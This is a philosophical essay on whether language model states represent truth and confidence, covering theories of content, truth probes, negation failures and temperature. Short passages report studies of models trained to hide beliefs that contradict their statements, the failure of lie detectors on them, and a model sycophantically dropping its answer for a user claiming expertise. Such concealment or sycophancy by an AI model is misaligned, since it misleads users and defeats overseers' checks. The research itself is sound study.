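where H(z) is the uncertainty about z and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Suppose that half of a set of statements are true, and that a signal reads "high" for 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The uncertainty about a statement's truth is 1 bit before we read the signal and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the signal carries 0.53 bits. Any amount above zero is enough, and the other conditions do most of the excluding. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but its owner does nothing ink-related with the map, so it represents streets and not ink.

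Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, provides evidence against the rival explanation that a language model is an enormous look-up table of inputs and stored outputs. Researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of possible games, and then tested it on ordinary games. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, about as often as before, although a table of stored games would not have covered the missing ones.

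Successful behaviour doesn't prove that a system has a representation, though. In Yetman's example, a driver has to reach her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point. She might use a map, but she might also get there by taking every right turn. To exclude shortcuts like this, researchers have to change the system's internal states, as Neel Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. They used a probe to locate the network's record of the board, and when they switched a piece from one player to the other in that record, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. The network doesn't always rely on this record. Late in a game, it often computes its next move before it has computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

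Yetman takes no position on what gives such a state its content. Philosophers who want to answer that question from present facts have three main options.

### Links to other states

On *conceptual role* accounts, a state gets its content from the inferences that lead to it and follow from it. Logical words are the easiest case. One may infer "A and B" from the separate claims A and B, and may infer either claim from "A and B". Anyone disposed to use a word by these rules means *and* by it, whatever the word sounds like. For *capital*, the inferences would include the step from "Canberra is the capital" to "Parliament sits in Canberra". For a credence, some of the links to other states are numerical. A credence of 0.80 that Sydney is the capital should leave 0.20 for the claim that it is not, rise with supporting evidence and make the system readier to act on the claim that it is.

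Researchers looking for such a role in a language model would have to change one state and see whether the others change to fit. The softmax forces token probabilities to add up to 1, so the fact that they do is not evidence of such a role, even though credences in competing answers should also add up to 1.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that even a perfect fit would not be enough. An AND-gate, a circuit component that is on only when both its inputs are on, fits the rules for "and", yet its states may stand for nothing but high and low voltage. The rules yield the meaning of "and" only if the A and B they connect already have contents that can be true or false. Adding up to one is likewise not enough to give numbers content, since the slices of a cake also add up to one cake.

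Conceptual role can therefore determine content only if some states get their content in another way. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate, while theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. His own theory relies on something like information for perception and on inferential role for thought.

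### Likeness in structure

A *structural correspondence* is a match between relations. In its strictest form, it is a way f of pairing internal states with things in the world so that, for any two internal states a and b,

a has relation R to b if and only if f(a) has relation S to f(b).

In a rat's brain, place cells for neighbouring locations tend to have strongly excitatory connections with each other, so the strength of the connections reflects how close the locations are. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses this correspondence to find the shortest path to a goal.

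Matches of this kind are easy to find. Ten activations ranked by size match any ten cities ranked by population. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives the example of a hypothetical frog whose brain states happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The paper excludes such cases by requiring that the system exploit the match. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and the system's success at its task must depend on how close the match is.

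There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues found that some language models answer questions about capitals by adding a vector, or list of numbers, to the activations for the country. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding it had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the model's ranking.

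A colour experiment that Yetman describes also suggests that relations matter. Researchers showed a model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. When the researchers reassigned the names but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it was 13%.

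These results leave open whether the match that matters is with the world or with patterns in text, which depends on the system's task.

### The best interpretation

On interpretive accounts, a system's states have whatever contents best explain what the whole system does, given the information it has. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how we could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, and David Lewis asked how we could do it from all the physical facts about the stranger. Chalmers proposes a similar project for AI, which he calls *propositional interpretability*. The aim is to work out a system's attitudes to propositions from the computational facts about it and relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers counts a network's history among the computational facts, so his project isn't purely functional, but an interpreter could leave the history out.

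The long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals, judgments and credences. Chalmers's sample log, for a chess program, includes a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win. Existing methods are far from producing such a log. Researchers can edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly there, as we would expect if the edit had changed a belief. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also finds it unclear how to extend probes from belief-like states to probabilities.

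One difficulty with probabilities is that behaviour depends on goals as well. Suppose that a system values a right answer at 1, a wrong one at −c and silence at 0. With a credence of p, it does better to answer than to stay silent if

p − (1 − p)c > 0, that is, if c < p/(1 − p).

A system that starts answering when its signal reaches 0.9 might have a credence of 0.9 at that point and treat a wrong answer as 9 times as bad as a right answer is good (c = 9). It might instead have a credence of 0.7 and a c of about 2.3. An interpreter can't tell which is true just by observing when the system answers, but might be able to by also varying the penalty for errors.

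Interpreters also tend to see more content than is there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move on a screen and described pursuit, fear and escape.

### Present roles include the errors

A state's present role consists of what the state does, so the state can't depart from that role as it could from a selected function. Suppose a model's *capital* state leads it from France to Paris, from Japan to Tokyo and from Australia to Sydney. The step to Sydney is as much a part of the state's role as the other two. If the whole role determines the content, the disjunction problem returns, because the state could mean *best-known city* and the model would have made no mistake.

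One reply is that only a state's idealised role counts, meaning the role it would have without distractions or other interference. This accounts for slips, as when a model says "Canberra" when asked directly and "Sydney" only at the end of a very long conversation. It doesn't help with a model that says "Sydney" under all conditions. We also can't define ideal conditions as those in which the model is right without already knowing what its states mean. We could instead give more weight to the links that are central to a concept. If the model also holds that a country's parliament sits in its capital and that Australia's sits in Canberra, then "Sydney" conflicts with the rest of the role. The conflict shows that at least one step is wrong, but not which one, and if the model also puts the parliament in Sydney, there is no conflict.

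Interpretive accounts explain consistent errors better. Chalmers suggests that a model which consistently gives the same wrong answer has a false belief, while one whose answer changes with the wording of the prompt makes different judgments at different times. If a model sends tourists to Sydney to see the federal parliament, we can explain its advice by a false belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, but not by a true belief that Sydney is the country's best-known city.

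Consider again the badger that always digs with an effort of 0.9, though only 70% of patches have ever held grubs. On this approach, an interpreter who assumes that the badger is after food will say that its signal means 90% and has always been too high, which was hard to conclude from its history. The interpreter could instead suppose that the badger expects grubs in 70% of patches and enjoys digging. But if the badger also multiplies its readings for independent conditions, 90% makes better sense of everything it does. The drawback is that the verdict depends on assumptions about the badger's goals and rationality.

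The steps to Paris, Tokyo and Sydney include one error if we match them with capitals and none if we match them with best-known cities. Defenders of structural accounts can appeal to the system's task to choose between these matches. If the task is to name capitals, the match with capitals explains the model's successes, and the mismatch over Australia explains its failure. But *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* follows Shea in taking the task from the training history, which makes the standard of success historical even though the structure is a present fact. We could take the task from present use instead, but the standard would then come from the users. The same network would be wrong about Australia when a geography teacher uses it and right when a marketing firm uses it to learn which city people think of first.

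Yetman avoids the problem by tying representation to robust behaviour, successful or not, and by not requiring that a representation could be wrong. Someone who confuses north and south when reading an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost. A driver who stays on the highways can get by with a map that is wrong about everything else. These examples show that an error in a state is different from a failure of the system. But they depend on there being a fact about what each map shows, and Yetman's conditions don't specify what would make a state in a network accurate or inaccurate.

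Robert Cummins distinguishes a state's content from its target, which is what the state is aimed at on a particular occasion. When Nanda's team altered Othello-GPT's record of the board, the record came to have the content that a certain piece was the player's own. Its target was the position that the listed moves had produced, in which the piece was the opponent's. The state was wrong because its content differed from its target, even though the network's later processing was normal. We can identify both from present facts. We identify the content from the moves the network goes on to predict, and the target from what the record normally depends on, which is the moves in the input.

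This works well for an error that researchers introduce in a single run. Suppose instead that the network always records one corner the wrong way round. We could say that it is always wrong about the corner, or that it correctly predicts the moves of a slightly different game. Without reference to a task, facts about what the network does now may not settle which description is right.

### Duplicates, copies and unused signals

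Historical and functional accounts often agree about ordinary trained models, so unusual cases are a better test. In the first case, a faulty computer fills a disk with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. Like the accidental duplicate of the rat, this network has no history of selection, so its states have no content on teleosemantic theories. On a conceptual role account, they have the same content as the trained model's states, because all the links are the same. On a structural account, they also have that content if present use can set the task, but not if training must set it.

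On interpretive accounts, what the chance network can represent depends largely on whether content requires contact with the world. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. People there use the word "water" for XYZ, although nothing relevant in their heads differs from ours. By the same reasoning, the chance network may not be able to refer to Sydney, because neither the city nor anyone's talk of it influenced the weights. Chalmers holds that mental states also have *narrow* content, which depends only on what is inside the system and resembles a description such as "the clear liquid around here". The chance network would have the same narrow content as the network it duplicates.

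*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* uses an example that seems to support the teleosemantic verdict. An ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that looks like an English sentence, but the ant has not asserted anything. The trail is a single accident, though, while the chance network would go on to answer thousands of new questions as well as the trained one. An engineer who used the same probes on both networks would get the same readings. The functional verdict is more useful for predicting what a network will do. The teleosemantic verdict might also soon change, because the network's states would begin to acquire functions if a company kept it for its good answers.

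Ordinary copies are an easier case because both accounts can give them the original's content. On a teleosemantic account, the copies inherit the original's functions because a developer installs a model on a thousand servers for what the original does. On a functional account, they have the same content as long as their states play the same role. If another company builds a copy into a product that uses one of its signals differently, the signal's content can change at once on a functional account, but on a teleosemantic account it changes only after the new use has had time to select for something.

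Developers can merge two networks by averaging their weights. Suppose each parent computes a signal by multiplying an input by two weights, which are 2 and 1 in one parent and 1 and 2 in the other. Both parents turn an input of 0.40 into a signal of 0.80. In the merged network both weights are 1.5, so the same input gives 0.90. Suppose also that 80% of the claims that produce this input are true. If the merged network inherits its parents' rule that a signal of 0.80 means 80%, 0.90 means 90%, and so on, then 0.90 is too high. On a functional account, whether it is too high depends on how the rest of the merged network now responds to it. If the network responds to 0.90 as the parents responded to 0.80, the signal means 80% and is accurate.

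The last case is a signal that carries information about truth but that nothing in the network uses. On teleosemantic theories it has no content because training did not select it for anything, and on most functional accounts it has none because it has no role. The two views differ if the signal once had a use. If fine-tuning disconnects a state that pre-training kept because it registered capitals, the state may keep its function for a while, as a damaged gland does, but its present role ends immediately. The signal could still have content on an interpretive account that requires only information.

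Showing that nothing uses a signal is also difficult. Yetman compares the problem to a house that catches fire from burning grease and lightning at once. The house would have burned down without the lightning, but the lightning was still one of the causes. Similarly, a network that uses a signal may behave normally when researchers disable it, because another mechanism has the same effect.

| | Chance duplicate | Exact copy | Merged network | Unused signal |
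|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleosemantics | No content at first | Same as the original | Inherited from the parents, if their functions survive | None, unless it had a use before |
| Conceptual role | Same as the trained model | Same while its role is the same | Depends on its present links | None |
| Structural correspondence | Same only if present use sets the task | Same if the task is the same | Depends on whether the match survives | None |
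| Interpretation | Same narrow content, perhaps no reference to real places | Same while it behaves the same in similar surroundings | Whatever best explains its behaviour | None, unless information is enough |

### Two sceptical arguments

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* rests on two main premises, that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. The paper supports the first premise with ambiguous words. A woman who says "a bat is stuck in the window" may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and what she has said depends on which she intends, even if everyone else present misunderstands her. Her intention can be implicit, so it is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to use the word. On this argument, a model's "95% sure" has only what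 the paper calls *ersatz* meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced it.

The second premise is weaker. One of the paper's reasons is that a model uses the same vector for both senses of "bat", which is true of the initial embedding but not of the vectors that later blocks produce. The paper's view that models store information only about tokens is hard to reconcile with the Eiffel Tower edit. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is about words, not internal states. A frog has no communicative intentions either, yet teleosemanticists attribute content to states of its visual system.

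The paper's example of English* is more of a problem for functional accounts. English* has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were also the same, a network trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. Nothing inside a network could then determine by itself what its words are about. A conceptual role account based only on internal links has to give both networks the same content. An account that includes the network's surroundings can distinguish them, as Putnam distinguished the two meanings of "water". The paper answers that causal connections are everywhere and that most effects don't represent their causes. But besides causal connections, structural and interpretive accounts require that the system use the state.

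In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that the major theories of mind can't explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything, because each starts from a system already organised to do so. The argument concerns a demanding kind of representation, in which a state is about something, later processing responds to what it is about, and a mistake counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment. Wu regards language models as the first systems to perform at a high cognitive level without clearly having this kind of representation.

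Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation. The objection to teleosemantics is that selection can give a state content only if something downstream already uses the state to guide behaviour, and this use is part of what needs explaining. But we can describe the beginnings of such use without mentioning content. A cell fires when a shadow passes, and a muscle contracts when the cell fires. If animals with this connection catch more flies, selection can preserve it. Wu could reply that the cell and the muscle don't yet amount to representation in the demanding sense, since the animal isn't organised to treat a wasted movement as a mistake. The dispute would then be about how much representation requires rather than about circularity.

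The charge of circularity applies more directly to Yetman's conditions. A system can exploit the information in R only if its behaviour depends on R in what Yetman calls a "content-relevant way", which seems to assume that R has a content. We can describe the Othello case without that assumption. The researchers trained a probe to pair patterns of activation with board positions. When they changed a pattern, the network's predictions changed to suit the position paired with the new pattern. The researchers chose the pairing themselves, but an arbitrary one would almost certainly have failed this test, which is evidence that the correspondence was in the network and not only in their description of it.

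## Internal states that separate true from false statements

Researchers used a probe to find Othello-GPT's record of the board. Many teams have used the same method to look for a *truth-tracking state* in language models, which is an internal state that differs reliably between true and false statements. The 0.35 in the Sydney example came from a probe of this kind.

### Building a truth probe

The researcher collects statements whose truth is easy to check, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam"). She runs each one through the model and saves the activations from one processing block, or *layer*. She usually takes them at the full stop, because by then the network has processed the whole statement. This gives her a list of numbers, x, for each statement, 4,096 of them in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. She then fits a classifier,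 typically

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)),

where w·x multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting adjusts the weights w until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*. A simpler method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activations of the true statements minus those of the false ones.

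Finally, she tests the probe on new statements, ideally about other topics or in other forms. Most studies report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and chance performance gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

A classifier given thousands of numbers per statement might find a pattern in almost anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Their probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights. The difference the probes detected between true and false statements therefore came from the model's training.

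Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method in 2022 that doesn't need labels. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so their probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1. The method looks for the direction with the lowest average value of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises pairs that don't add up to 1. The second penalises giving every statement 0.5, which adds 0.25 per pair to the loss, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 add only 0.01. Swapping them to 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same loss, so the researcher still has to work out which end of the direction means *true*. The method is attractive because she can look for the direction using questions whose answers she doesn't know.

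### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on labelled statements and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. Burns's method also gave unstable results when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased statements using negations.

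One explanation is that a probe can succeed on simple statements by detecting whether the words in them are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are but "Denver" and "Vietnam" are not. "Paris is not in France" contains the same association as "Paris is in France" but is false, so a probe that detects only association will get it wrong.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their datasets with this problem in mind. They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and trained some probes on statements together with their opposites. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. Model size seemed to affect how consistently true and false statements separated. In the 13-billion model, they separated in opposite directions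 for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a probe fitted to one kind would be wrong about the other. In the 70-billion model, they separated in the same direction for both kinds.

They also tested whether the probes merely detected probable text. They trained other probes on text with no factual content that ended with either the most likely word or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the false statements tended to be more probable. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country. The truth probes must therefore have detected more than how probable the text was.

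### Tests since 2025

Negation is less of a problem for probes in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that the earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that did barely better than chance would pass.

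The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports results from probing all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers it handled both kinds well. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would have concluded that the model has no general truth direction.

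Even in good layers, probes transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". In one test, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probe trained on shorter lists could not detect it. All four models tested were small, with at most 9 billion weights.

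*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. It failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. It also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements violated the instruction. However, a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, and that training on one kind of truth often misses the general ones. Fine-tuning may make these harder to find. On the cases where the model agreed with the user, probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements scored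 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

A direction that separates true from false statements in every existing dataset might still fail on the next one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on ordinary prompted lies, where detection had improved with model capability. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

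### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

*Accuracy* requires that what a probe decodes from the state is mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The evidence for accuracy is strong on simple statements, but accuracy is more modest on harder material. When Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions, 55% of its answers were right, compared with 64% of the answers that their probe rated above 0.5.

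*Coherence* requires that the decoded values fit together. Rephrasing a statement shouldn't change its value, a statement and its negation should get opposite values, and the method should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Bao and colleagues found better-than-chance transfer to sentences joined by "and" or "or". But AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. A probe that gave 0.9 to every true statement and 0.6 to every false one would have a perfect AUROC, although the values for each statement and its negation would add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The transfer results are therefore some evidence of coherent yes-or-no beliefs, but very little evidence of coherent credences.

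Coherence is also too easy to satisfy. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the property *most Westerners believe this*, like truth, usually applies to either a statement or its negation, but not both. This may be why Burns's method doesn't reliably find truth.

*Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method work across subjects. If the direction flipped between geography and arithmetic, we would need to know the subject before we could read the state. Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe supports uniformity, while the counting tests are evidence against it, at least in small models. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this criterion as partly practical. A model might track truth piecemeal, in a way we can't follow with present tools, and better tools could reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss.

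*Use* requires that the model rely on the state to determine its output, as a person relies on a belief. A probe can read a state just as well when the model doesn't use it, so researchers have to test for use by changing the state and seeing what happens to the output.

Marks and Tegmark did this by giving Llama-2-13B statements about Spanish vocabulary and having it label them TRUE or FALSE. While the model processed a false statement, they added the truth direction to its activations, by enough to turn the average false statement into the average true one as the probe reads them. For true statements they subtracted it. They measured the effect as

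(D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. Suppose D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. If the change raises the false statements to 0.56, the effect is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. That was the effect they found with the difference between averages for statements about cities and their negations. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. A fitted classifier's direction, from the same data, managed only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary about equally well. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't reveal which direction the network relies on.

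An effect on the output doesn't establish what the direction represents, either. The direction from the probable-text data, which generally predicted truth poorly, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are correlated in the Spanish vocabulary.

The experiment also tested only the model's verdicts on truth, but a belief should affect much more than that. Ying and colleagues ran a broader test. They shifted the internal states of an 8-billion-weight Llama model along various directions and measured the ratio between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log by 0.07. So the direction that best satisfied uniformity did worse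 on use than most of the narrower ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, which a probe can read but the network doesn't use as a unit.

### How much error is possible

The accuracy criterion may be circular. If a state has to be accurate to count as representing truth, then a state that is often wrong doesn't represent truth at all, so it can't be said to represent truth badly.

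Herrmann and Levinstein reply with a comparison to Davidson's interpreter, who first assumes that a stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can later discover that the stranger is wrong about monetary policy. Similarly, a probe only has to be accurate on settled questions that the model should be able to answer. If it is accurate on those, researchers can apply it to other questions and treat its false readings as the model's false beliefs. A state can meet the criteria to a greater or lesser degree, so there is no cut-off.

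This avoids the circle only if the probe detects the same thing in the new domain. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 970 of 1,000 settled statements in geography but only 10 of 40 about the capitals of federations. Its overall accuracy is still 94%. The 30 misses might reflect false beliefs. They might also show that the direction doesn't carry over to these questions, as happened with counting, or that the state represents which city people associate with a country, in which case the misses aren't errors in the state.

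The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. In the early layers that Poulis and colleagues studied, the readings were right about nearly all affirmative statements and wrong about nearly all negated ones. It is much simpler to suppose that the state in layer 7 represents something other than truth than that it holds true beliefs about where cities are and false beliefs about where they are not. Scattered errors give no such reason to reinterpret a state. A state can therefore often be wrong and still represent truth, as long as no other content explains its hits and misses better. Interventions can also help explain a miss. If the model sends visitors to Sydney to see the federal parliament, and changing the state makes it send them to Canberra, the original miss was probably the model's own mistake.

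Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model trained on falsehoods could have beliefs that were reasonable but mostly wrong. They prefer accuracy to reasonableness because accuracy is easier to test and better explains success. That is a good reason for researchers to start with accurate states, but it doesn't show that accuracy is part of what it is to represent truth. The deceived model's states could work the same way as a well-informed model's. Teleosemantics avoids this problem, since on that view a vervet monkey's call can mean *eagle* even if most calls are false alarms.

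Experiments seldom test cases where the model's opinion differs from the facts, because researchers usually choose facts that the model knows. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), for example, discarded every question that the model got wrong in its ordinary role as an assistant. Its results therefore can't show whether a probe follows the facts or the model's opinion.

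### True, commonly said or rewarded

Even an accurate and useful state may represent something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark admit that they can't distinguish *true* from *commonly believed* using their simple, uncontroversial statements. Bao and colleagues think truth probes probably capture the overlap between the two.

This is a serious possibility because of how these states arise. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. The network first memorised the facts and then learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. A teleosemanticist could use this to explain why training keeps a truth-tracking state. But the network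 predicts better by detecting whether a passage agrees with what it has memorised. If most of the text named Sydney as Australia's capital, the passages that correctly named Canberra would be the ones that disagreed.

To separate truth from a rival, researchers need statements for which the two come apart. Von Klinski and colleagues built three such sets:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt includes a scoring rule that rewards false answers, along with examples answered falsely, so that the next false answer is more probable than the true one. This also separates truth from what the prompt rewards.
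- *Persona belief.* The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not express it.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

In another test, they had models play characters such as a flat-earther and placed both true and false answers after the same character description. The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

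| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

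The first two probes easily distinguished truth from likelihood, but all three older ones ranked wrong answers in the right format above correct answers in the wrong format. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe themselves and designed its training data to separate truth from these rivals, so its perfect scores aren't surprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence. They still expect more rivals, because on another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the first three tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

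None of these tests separates truth from what people commonly say, because hardly anyone disputes that 7 + 6 is 13 or that the Earth is round. A better test would use popular mistakes that the model doesn't make. A researcher could train a probe on uncontroversial statements, then compare its readings for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", after checking that the false version is more common in text. A probe that tracks truth would give Canberra the higher reading, and one that tracks common assertion would give it to Sydney. Even a probe that favored Canberra might be tracking *what reference books say* instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein note that *true and easy to verify online* fits any dataset that researchers can label with confidence.

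Arithmetic offers a way around this, because a model can work out sums that nobody has written down. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on two-step sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", few of which are likely to be common in text. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, this probe separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Common assertion can't easily explain that result, but it could also reflect the answer the model was about to give, since the probe read the activations just before the reply. Without the question in the prompt, the same kind of probe transferred only weakly. A probe trained on one-step sums transferred without the question, also at 0.96, but sums like "37 + 15 = 52" are much more likely to appear in the training text.

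## What confidence signals are about

Researchers usually test truth probes on statements they have written themselves, but a confidence signal comes with an answer the model has given. The signal might therefore be about that answer, or about what the model will do with it, rather than about the answer's subject, such as Australia. There are at least four candidates for the signal's content.

| Candidate content | What a reading of 0.80 on "Sydney" would mean | What would make it wrong |
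|---|---|---|
| How the text continues | "Sydney" comes next in 80% of passages like this one | It comes next more or less often |
| How likely the proposition is | There is an 80% chance that Sydney is the capital | The evidence, or whichever standard applies to credences, calls for another figure |
| How likely the model's own answer is to be correct | Answers like the one just given are correct 80% of the time | They are correct more or less often |
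| Readiness to commit to the answer | The model is strongly inclined to stand by "Sydney" | This depends on whether the signal predicts commitment or calls for it |

Changes to the conversation can affect these contents differently. If the user asks the model to write as a careless tourist, "Sydney" becomes a more likely continuation, but it is no more likely to be the capital. If someone edits the transcript so that the model appears to have answered "Canberra", its confidence that Sydney is the capital should stay the same, but its confidence in the answer attributed to it should change. If the user adds that a mistake will make her miss a flight, the model should be less ready to commit to an answer, even though that answer is just as likely to be correct.

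### Three ways to measure a credence

When researchers say that a model is 80% confident, they usually mean that it is confident in a proposition or an answer. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean this literally, because the statements look like descriptions and researchers support them with measurements. They argue that the claim isn't shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about film directors and cities, not only in claims about which token comes next. They also argue that it isn't shorthand for any number that engineers can extract and calibrate, because many of these researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, and a model that merely imitated a well-calibrated person would not meet that goal.

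This argument is about what researchers mean, which could still be false. The best argument that models have credences is that credences would explain what models can do, such as describing a simulated environment after moving through it by text commands. Keeling and Street think this conclusion is premature, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same success. They don't think truth probes settle the matter either. A probe would also beat chance if the model had *desires* about propositions that tended to be stronger when the propositions were true. And because credences come in degrees, a state that only marks a proposition as true is not a credence.

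They then question each method of measuring a model's credence. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is, but because of random sampling, the same network might answer "95" one time and "90" the next, and both numbers can't be its credence.

Asking many times gets around this. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 replies out of 100, researchers infer a confidence of about 95%. However, the spread of replies depends on the *temperature*, a setting T chosen by the user. The software divides every logit by T before it applies the softmax:

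p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

Suppose that in the Sydney example one token besides the two cities has the remaining 0.05 probability. "Sydney" then has a probability of 0.80 at T = 1, 0.96 at T = 0.5 and 0.59 at T = 2, although the model's weights are the same in each case. If a credence is something in the model, a probability that the user can change by adjusting T is not a reliable sign of it.

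One reply is that the probabilities at the temperature used in training, typically 1, aren't arbitrary, because training corrected the weights by comparing the text with those probabilities. Keeling and Street accept this as a way to avoid the distortion, along with a similar rule about sampling. (Some systems sample only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the example model would say "Sydney" every time.) But they still see no positive reason to think that the spread of answers reveals a credence. The reply also supports the first candidate content over the others, because training at T = 1 makes the probabilities good predictions of text but doesn't make that temperature special for estimating whether an answer is correct.

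The remaining method uses the model's output probabilities directly, for instance by deriving a credence from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Keeling and Street find no satisfactory rule for converting these probabilities into credences, partly because the probabilities change when the question is reworded.

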